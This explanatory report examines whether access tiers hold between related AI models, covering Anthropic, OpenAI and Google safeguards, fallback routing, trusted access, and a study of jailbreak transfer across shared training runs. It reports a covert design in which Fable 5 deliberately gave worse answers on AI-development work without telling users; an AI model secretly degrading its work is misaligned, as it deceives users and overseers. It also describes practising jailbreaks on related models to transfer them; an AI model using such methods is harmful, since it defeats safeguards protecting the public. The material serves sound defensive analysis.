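# Do security boundaries hold between AI models that share a training lineage?

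## What is promised for a model, and how can two models be related?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually offer several at once. The strongest may be open only to approved customers, while anyone can pay for a cheaper one. These models are often related. Two of them may have started from the same partly trained model or learned from the same text, or one may have learned from the other's answers. A model's lineage is the weights, training runs, data, tokenizer and teacher models it descends from, and a relative is any model that shares some part of that lineage. The security question is whether open access to the cheaper model brings an outsider closer to something the company means to protect in the restricted one.

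In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations through *Project Glasswing*, a programme for defensive security work. The price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone at $5 and $25 for the same amounts of input and output. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cybersecurity, partly by design, since Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce that skill specifically. Anthropic also added safeguards that block high-risk security requests and invited security professionals to apply for verification.

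Anthropic did not say how Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are related. If they have little in common except their developer, Opus 4.7 is no more useful to an attacker than any other capable model. If both came from one training run, a weakness somebody finds in the public Opus 4.7 might well exist in the restricted Mythos Preview too.

### How a model comes about

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer starts with a network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are random, and adjusts them until the network is good at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. A pretraining run is one complete pretraining from one set of random starting weights, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text but does not yet reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant and includes most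 of its safety training.

A tokenizer cuts a model's input into pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Customers notice the tokenizer mainly through its effect on their bills. Opus 4.7 came with a new one, and Anthropic warned that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as in Opus 4.6.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies distill their own models to get small, cheap versions, and a rival can attempt it without permission by collecting a model's answers. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, inspect and retrain such an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

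A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks vary considerably in how much they unlock, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed scale for their severity. One defence is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break a system of this kind. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This is strong evidence that the system resists universal jailbreaks, which work across all kinds of requests, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who needs only one answer. Instead of refusing a blocked request, a provider can pass it to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. It can also offer vetted users a version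 with fewer restrictions, known as trusted access.

### Boundaries and product differences

Computer security has a useful way to tell which gaps between two models are matters of security. Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix. It defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The classic example is the line between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs. Microsoft names ten boundaries in Windows and gives each a goal specific enough that a violation can be recognised. One such goal is that a user cannot access or tamper with another user's data without authorisation. When somebody reports a flaw, the company asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to fix. A 2018 draft, quoted in The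 Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), used the wording "a promise made by a security boundary". "Promise" is a better word than "goal" for AI models because it directs attention to what the provider has undertaken to do.

Microsoft treats a component as a security boundary only if it has named it as one. Windows sometimes asks an administrator to confirm an action. Under Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, a way around that prompt is not a vulnerability, though many people would take the prompt for a security barrier. Windows Server Containers keep programs apart but run on a shared kernel, and Microsoft advises against relying on them where tenants may be hostile to each other. These containers are probably the closest thing in Windows to two AI models with a common lineage, because in both cases things that look separate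 to the customer rest on the same component.

Microsoft puts defence-in-depth features between boundaries and non-boundaries. These features make an attack harder but have known limits by design. Many safeguards on AI models look more like these features than like boundaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report that accompanies their release, calls its cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Microsoft would not describe the kernel boundary that way. Researchers do find holes in it, but each one is a defect to repair, whereas a classifier has an error rate from the start.

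A boundary exists only where the provider has promised that a particular group of people will not get a particular thing. Price, speed and general quality are product differences, not boundaries. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said the new model performed at the level of the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, gave its price as $4 and $20 per million tokens, 60% below Fable 5.1. This broke no promise, because it is ordinary commerce for a cheaper product to catch up with a more expensive one.

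### What providers promise

AI companies' announcements are less exact than Microsoft's table, so outsiders have to infer the companies' promises from launch posts, system cards and access rules. Three kinds of promise recur in these documents.

A provider may promise to withhold a capability, so that ordinary users will not get help with high-risk cybersecurity work, for example, from any of its models. It may promise to keep a tier closed, so that only approved users can reach a particular model or configuration. It may also promise to keep certain information about the model or its use confidential.

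A promise about a capability is separate from a promise about a tier, though the two are easy to confuse because a company often makes both at once. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, which makes it a closed tier. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, but security teams must pass verification to use their advanced cyber capabilities, so the tier is open while the capability is restricted. A closed tier can also be temporary. Google first limited its Gemini 4 Carbon model to cybersecurity companies and then released it worldwide, as Moon (2026) reported on 10 November in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. An outsider who uses the model after that date is not breaching a security boundary.

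Confidentiality covers a model's weights, its training data and the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which providers often hide or summarise. Anthropic describes the data behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of model reasoning from 6,708 public records of AI agents running on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They recovered 62 API keys, 33 passwords and seven private keys, so more than trade secrets leaked. Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in its line with classifiers meant to stop people extracting its reasoning. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has also legally obliged providers of the most capable general-purpose models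 to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

### Kinds of kinship

Two models can share more or less of their lineage. From closest to loosest:

1. Same weights, different safeguards. The two products are one model behind different filters, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and with their successors, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers at a single price.
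2. Same pretraining run, different post-training. A developer takes one base model and makes two assistants from it. What the base model learned is common to both, while their manners, refusals and some skills can differ.
3. Same data recipe, another run. A data recipe is the choice, filtering and mixing of the text for pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compare models that share a recipe but differ in the pretraining seed, a number that fixes both the random starting weights and the order in which the data arrives. Such models have read the same library in a different order, from a different starting point.
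4. Teacher and student. The student has learned from the teacher's outputs and may share nothing else with it, not even a maker.
5. Shared tokenizer only. The models cut text into the same pieces and otherwise have separate histories.

The kinds are ordered by how much the models have in common, not by danger, which has to be measured. A pair of models can belong to more than one kind. A company that distils its large model into a smaller one will often use the same tokenizer and much of the same data for both, and if the student starts from the teacher's base model, the pair belongs to the second kind as well as the fourth. Product names are poor evidence of how two models are related. Opus 4.7 is by name the direct successor of Opus 4.6, but the tokenizer changed between them, and a customer cannot tell from the name whether Anthropic also began a new pretraining run.

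### How a relative can weaken a promise

In the simplest case, a related model has the very thing the boundary protects. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that the restricted Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the cheaper Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model. A model on general sale then had the skill, as measured by those tests, and only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using it. Sonnet 5.5 followed within a week. Anthropic rated its cyber capabilities as comparable to those of Opus 5 and, for the first time, gave a Sonnet model the kind of restrictions it had reserved for its most capable models.

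This is likely to recur because cybersecurity skill comes with general coding skill. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it described Mythos Preview's cybersecurity strength as a direct result of its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and modify complex code can also find vulnerabilities in it. General coding skill is what companies most want to sell in their cheaper models, so those models tend to have the withheld capability too. The attempt to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skill in training was meant to separate the two skills.

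A related model can also serve as a practice target. Someone who wants to get past the safeguards of a closely monitored model can first look for an attack on one that is cheaper, less monitored or, if its weights are open, running unmonitored on their own machine. An attack found on one model is said to transfer if it also works on another. Such practice affects both access promises. When an open product and a closed one share weights, jailbreaking the open product gives nearly the same access as the closed tier, because the safeguards were most of the difference between them.

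Finally, a model can reveal facts about a related model. Anyone who pays for a public model can count the tokens in a given text, and if a restricted model uses the same tokenizer, that customer has learned something about it without having access to it. How much the customer can also learn about the restricted model's training data, design or size depends on what the two models share. This is mostly a threat to confidentiality, though knowing more about a model may also make it easier to attack.

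### The unrelated baseline

A related model may help an attacker for reasons other than shared lineage. Chang and colleagues point out that all models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail under the strongest jailbreaks. Any two models will therefore fail on some of the same inputs, so an attacker gets some benefit from practising even on an unrelated model.

The right comparison is with what an outsider could achieve using an equally capable model of a different lineage, the unrelated baseline. For transfer it comes down to a subtraction:

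effect of kinship = success rate of attacks found on the relative − success rate of attacks found on the unrelated model

In a hypothetical case, attacks developed on a related model work on the protected model 60% of the time, and attacks developed on an unrelated model work 55% of the time. Kinship then accounts for 5 percentage points. Reporting only that 60% of attacks transfer from the cheaper sibling would be accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to withdraw that sibling, because attackers could still succeed 55% of the time using the unrelated model. If attacks from the unrelated model worked only 10% of the time, kinship would account for 50 points, and the case against releasing the sibling would be strong.

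Detecting small differences also takes a lot of data. If each of those rates came from 200 independent attempts, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, and a gap of 5 could easily be chance. With 2,000 attempts each, the standard error falls to about 1.6, and the same gap is much less likely to be chance.

Comparing a relative with an unrelated model isolates the effect of kinship only if the two are otherwise similar. If the relative is strong and the unrelated model is weak, the difference between their results also reflects capability. If the relative has open weights and the unrelated model is available only through a paid service, the difference also reflects the kind of access. If an unrelated open-weight model already does a task as well as the relative, the relative gives an outsider little new capability. For confidential facts, the baseline is usually low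 because an unrelated model holds little information about the particular choices that went into the model being protected, so most of what leaks through a relative is due to kinship.

One objection is that this test is too lenient on providers. As more capable models are released, the baseline rises, and each company can cite the others' models to argue that its own release is harmless. The objection has some merit, because a protected model has a serious problem if 55% of attacks from an unrelated model succeed against it. But that problem lies in the model's safeguards, and restricting access to related models would not fix it.

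The harder, practical problem is that a researcher has to know which models are related, and how, to run the subtraction, and providers of commercial models often don't disclose this. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by post-training 150 models from base models whose ancestry is public. None has more than about a billion parameters (individual weights), so they are all far smaller than the models companies restrict.

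## How do providers separate their access tiers?

Providers rarely publish a model's ancestry, but they explain a fair amount about how their access tiers differ, because customers want to know why a request failed and what access they can apply for. To separate tiers, a provider can train refusals into a model's weights, or train a copy of the model further for approved users, which gives the restricted tier its own set of weights. It can also leave the weights unchanged and put a safety classifier around the model, or tie permissions to accounts, so that one customer gets an answer where another gets a refusal.

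These barriers fail in different ways. Bypassing a classifier gives an attacker access to the whole model behind it. An attacker who overcomes a trained refusal gets only that model's abilities, which may be weaker than those of a version trained specially for approved users. Someone with a stolen account can use the restricted tier without attacking any model, so shared lineage doesn't affect this risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each combine several of these barriers but rely on them to different degrees.

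### Anthropic: one model under two names

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and restored both after a suspension that month. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with safeguards lifted in some areas. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the Project Glasswing members who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected those members to find Mythos 5 comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases, at less than half the price.

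At launch, Fable 5's classifiers screened for cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts at distillation. Anthropic deliberately made the first two categories broad. The cyber classifier covers writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network after a break-in. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. With Fable 5, it extended the block to most biology and chemistry requests, partly because the new models had become good at practical scientific work. In one test, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a gene-therapy virus's shell, without any training for the task.

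Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the public model, Fable 5, performs effectively the same as the restricted Mythos 5, so for most customers the two tiers are nearly always equivalent. The 5% is an early figure that counts sessions, not requests, and includes false alarms, so it is a poor measure of how many people were trying to misuse the model.

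Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. According to Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that when the model detected such work, it would give a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours, researchers objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the restriction visible.

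There is a security argument for keeping the fallback silent, because attackers who can see it learn exactly when a classifier has fired and can use that to adjust their next attempt. But honest users would have had no way to tell a degraded answer from an ordinary poor one, and many of the people affected would probably have been honest, since Anthropic describes the classifiers as prone to false alarms.

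### What happens to a flagged request

The system has changed since June. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In Anthropic's own apps a request goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers check the request along with everything else the model reads for it, including files, web search results and stored memory. A document can therefore trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.
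2. If a classifier fires, Fable stops, either before it has written anything or partway through its answer.
3. The topic determines what comes next. Most flagged requests go to an Opus model, which runs the same request in the same conversation. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.
4. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.
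5. Opus applies its own safeguards and may block the request again.

Users can turn off the switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Fable through the API get a response marked as stopped unless they have set up their own fallback.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have fallbacks of their own, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes. Put together, the two sets of rules send flagged requests to these places:

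| Topic of the flagged request | From Fable 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extraction of hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic evidently decides separately for each topic how far to trust each model. It lets Opus 5 answer biology questions that it keeps from Fable 5.2, but it redirects offensive cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. The classifiers that trigger these fallbacks also differ in breadth. Customers can use Opus 5 and 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) may fall back to another model. Fable models also help with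 routine security work, but Anthropic warns users to expect high fallback rates.

Providers that fall back to a weaker model assume it cannot do serious harm with the request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. That has to stay true as people build better tools around the older model. The claim is also about capability, not lineage, and Anthropic does not disclose whether Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share a base model.

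Anthropic charges for requests about biology, distillation or frontier AI development even when Fable refuses them before producing any output. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have the fewest false alarms. It does not charge for early refusals in cybersecurity, which is fair to the many legitimate security workers whom the classifier stops by mistake, but also makes it cheaper to probe the cyber classifier repeatedly.

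### Lifting one safeguard at a time

The classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so Anthropic can remove one and leave the others running. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. Anthropic called this second configuration Fable 5 in one paragraph of its announcement and Mythos 5 in another. The choice of name makes no technical difference, because "Mythos 5" is the name of a permission setting on a model that the public already uses.

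According to Anthropic's description, a Glasswing partner who asks about virology should still encounter a safety classifier. However, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only.

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for its cheaper models. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for fewer cyber restrictions on Opus, and life-science organisations can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program to use Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. The programmes do not always cover the newest models. According to Anthropic, organisations that already used Opus 4.8 under cyber verification could get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but Opus 5.5 was not yet part of the programme. A verified team that wanted fewer restrictions therefore had to use a weaker model.

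### How well Fable 5's classifiers held

Anthropic reported several tests of the cyber classifiers at launch.

In the simplest test, which involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. For this test, Anthropic set the model to block flagged requests instead of passing them on. A customer with fallback switched on would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how the product as a whole would respond.

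In the other tests, people or programs tried to get through. A public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams (testers who play the attacker) found none for long, multi-step tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". This partial success is probably the most informative result, because it makes the bounty hunters' failure, which is hard to judge without knowing their skill, less reassuring.

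Another outside partner sent harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the partner rated its safeguards the most robust of any model tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The test covers the easier end of what a determined attacker would try, because each request was a single message with no follow-up and a provider can prepare for techniques that are already public.

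Anthropic also let an automated attacker spend up to 400 turns on a short offensive task, restarting or rewinding whenever a safeguard stopped it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company cautions that most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. It says it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in its production system, which suggests that some jailbreaks did succeed on the simple tasks.

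Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. To help, it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

### OpenAI: filters, refusals and a separately trained model

OpenAI first separated access by account. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, and started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes two safeguards that applied to everyone: training to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and automated classifiers that looked for suspicious activity. Both were bound to hinder some legitimate work, because a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the software's owner or from a thief.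 The pilot used customers' identities to help distinguish between them. It also had an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more capable or more permissive models.

By May, OpenAI had three access levels, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with examples. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer classifier refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than much more capable.

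In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability. With default access, either a filter stops the request or the model offers a safer alternative. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration. When the user then asks to run it against a live target, GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. The customer's status was therefore enough to get the demonstration, but the riskier request to run it required a model with different training. Trusted access may also do more than relax a filter, since the model's own reply changed too. OpenAI does not explain how this works.

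In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme under its cyber defence programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, with its external filters removed. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained further to improve at specialised security work and refuse fewer requests. One reason for Blue was that the filters had been hindering defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said the new tier closed a gap that had left incident responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unable to use frontier models when it was under attack.

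### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for comparing filters with trained refusals. OpenAI tested how often each version completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing authentication or gaining higher privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% without filters, under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

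Removing the filters made a difference of half a percentage point, compared with 93 points for the extra training. For requests of this kind, then, the refusals trained into Sol's weights stop nearly everything without the filters. The half-point difference may be sampling noise. OpenAI does not give the number of requests, but with 1,000 independent requests for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points.

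This evaluation does not show how much the filters can stop by themselves. If the model would refuse a request anyway, removing the filter changes nothing, whether the filter was strong or useless. To measure the filter's own effect, OpenAI would have to put it around GPT-5.6-Cyber, which seldom refuses, and it reports no such test. OpenAI also designed the evaluation to show how far the Cyber model reduces refusals, so it uses high-risk requests, which a general model is most likely to decline. The filters evidently do matter for milder requests, since defenders complained about them.

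The figures also cover only ordinary requests. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to talk Sol out of its refusals, so the 2.0% rate on straightforward requests is very weak evidence of the rate after a skilled jailbreak. Refusals trained into the weights stay with the model wherever it is deployed, which helps if a filter fails. But further training can remove them, as GPT-5.6-Cyber shows.

An outsider who broke the refusals of Sol, the public model, would gain much of the skill of GPT-5.6-Cyber, the restricted model in Daybreak Red. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat every other OpenAI model at all tasks, but OpenAI's own results are mixed. The Cyber model was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. Sol was better at an exercise in finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber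 model's shorter reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Compared with Sol, Daybreak Red mostly offers fewer refusals, along with an advantage on some specialised tasks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "the same underlying model". This is slightly too strong, because further training produces different weights. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber share a pretraining run but had different post-training.

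OpenAI protects Daybreak itself mostly through account controls: identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal declarations. From 1 September 2026, it required every individual member to use a hardware security key, a physical device without which a stolen password is useless. Account security is a sensible priority because an intruder with a Daybreak Red account would have a model that answers 95% of these requests and would not need a jailbreak.

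Before OpenAI sets any of these tiers, it also has to decide whether to release the model. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High. Three days before it launched the Cyber model, it delayed its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in testing, while The Next Web reported a weaker finding, that OpenAI could not rule them out. So the main protection around Astra in August was that nobody outside OpenAI could use it. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

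The Next Web also points out that the framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. A model trained to refuse less can therefore pass the same threshold as a related model that refuses more, so only Daybreak's vetting separates access to the two.

### Google: a head start for defenders

Google's restricted tier has lasted for a much shorter time. Its Fairwind Program gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other high-priority defenders early access to advanced models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the aim as a "critical head start" against cyber threats. Some partners also get exclusive access to Gemini models for cybersecurity, which they can use in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

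Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to these vetted defenders, without cyber guardrails. Zorz (2026) added, in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, that developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait. According to *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)*, a guide by the software vendor Future AGI, Argon reached general availability in Google's API on 13 October, with real-time screening of conversation context for signs of cyber or biological misuse.

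Google's arrangement looks like Anthropic's, with one model behind different filters, although Google does not explicitly say that the weights are identical. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes model training, safeguards at the time of use, account enforcement and trusted access as separate measures, so Google uses most of the same barriers as its rivals.

Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon before releasing it widely. It announced the model on 28 October and limited it to vetted defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). According to TrustList's product listing, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release, and it promised wider access "as soon as possible" without giving a date. Google opened Carbon to developers, enterprises,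 scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

The exclusive period lasted 12 days for Argon's API and 13 for Carbon. That is enough time to patch some software before attackers have the same tool, but it can't be relied on to keep a capability out of circulation. After the general release, the lasting boundary is whatever screening remains on the public version. Google's headline result for Carbon, 88.2% on the vulnerability benchmark SEC-bench Pro, came from tests without guardrails, so it measures the model's skill rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

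### Safeguards on the cheaper models

Anthropic says it matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities. A cheaper model would therefore get lighter safeguards if it is weaker, however closely it is related to the restricted model. This is reasonable if the concern is what the cheaper model can do by itself, but it doesn't address the possibility that people will use the cheaper model to prepare an attack on the stronger one.

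Anthropic has extended safeguards to its cheaper models as those models have become more skilled. In June 2026 Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, although it had been one of the company's leading models months earlier. Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 all have their own safety systems, and so does the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. An Anthropic help page refers customers to real-time cyber safeguards "on Claude Opus and Sonnet" and does not mention Haiku, the company's smallest line of models. This suggests that Haiku has no blocking classifiers, but the omission is weak evidence, and Haiku may still have trained refusals or monitoring.

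Monitoring also varies by tier. The 30-day retention rule covers Mythos-class models, whereas Opus 5 is compatible with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who do not want their traffic stored. Anthropic might therefore have less data to examine after practice runs on Opus 5, the cheaper model.

OpenAI and Google are harder to assess. OpenAI's three announcements on trusted access cover its flagship and Cyber models but do not describe safeguards for the smaller mini versions. Google's safety report on Argon does not specify whether the company's cheaper Flash models use the same screening. An outsider would have to test both companies' models to learn which relative of a restricted model has the weakest protection.

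### The tiers side by side

| Provider | Tiers | What they share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 (public) and Mythos 5.2 (vetted users) | The underlying model and the price | Classifiers, which Anthropic lifts by topic for approved users |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and its fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | Undisclosed | Capability; each model also has its own safeguards |
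| Anthropic | Opus 5, standard and under cyber verification | The model | Fewer cyber restrictions for verified organisations |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard and through Daybreak Blue | The model, with its trained refusals | Outside filters and account approval |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | Sol, on which OpenAI built the Cyber model | Further training, outside filters and stricter account approval |
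| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, public and through Fairwind | Apparently the model | Cyber guardrails and account approval |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, before and after 10 November 2026 | Apparently the model | Account approval at first; now on general release |

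## Do models from the same training run fail to the same attacks?

OpenAI's Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber share a pretraining run, but outsiders don't know whether many other pairs of commercial models do. How much a shared run helps an attacker depends on how often it makes two models fail to the same jailbreaks. The most direct evidence comes from Chang and colleagues' experiments on small models, where they could change one part of the lineage at a time.

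### How the twin study worked

The design compares two models from one pretraining run with two models from separate runs on the same data, much as twin studies compare identical twins with ordinary siblings. Identical twins share everything they inherit, so the comparison gives an idea of how much inheritance matters.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models from an earlier project, DataDecide, which had used 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. They put every base model through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. Each model gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets, for a total of about 9.6 million answers. More than a third of the prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates, reusable texts that people wrote to get requests past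 a model's refusals. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

The share of answers that are not refusals is the model's vulnerability on that prompt. A model that refuses 5 times out of 20 has a vulnerability of 0.75. The full list of these numbers, one per prompt, is the model's vulnerability profile. Two models can break equally often overall and still have different profiles, as in this invented example:

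| Prompt | Model A breaks | Model B breaks | Model C breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 2 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| 3 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Models A, B and C each break in 40 of 80 attempts, so the overall rate alone would not distinguish them. But A and B break on nearly the same prompts, and their per-prompt break rates correlate at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A and C correlate at only 0.60. Prompt 2 usually breaks A but usually fails against C, and prompt 3 does the reverse.

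Twenty answers give a rough estimate of a model's true vulnerability. A second set of 20 would come out slightly differently, so even a perfect copy of a model would not correlate with the original at exactly 1. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how well each model's profile agrees with itself by comparing one half of its answers with the other half. They call the result the model's reliability and use it to scale up the raw correlation:

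corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

On the study's main data recipe, models from the same run had a raw correlation of 0.930. If both models have a reliability of 0.945, which is typical for that recipe, the corrected correlation is 0.930 ÷ 0.945 = 0.984. For models from separate runs, the raw correlation was 0.767 and the corrected one is 0.81.

### A shared run matters more than shared data

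Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models in several ways:

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Same template works best on both | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Success of the strongest prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | Not given | 58.7% | 91.9% |

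Moving to a new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 data recipes, the correlation was highest for pairs from the same run, lower for pairs from separate runs on the same data, and lowest for pairs trained on different data. The lowest correlation for any pair from the same run was 0.966, while the highest for any pair from separate runs on the same data was 0.857.

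The data recipe seems to have more effect on how often a model breaks than on which prompts break it. It accounted for about half of the variation in average vulnerability, but about a quarter when a different AI model did the judging.

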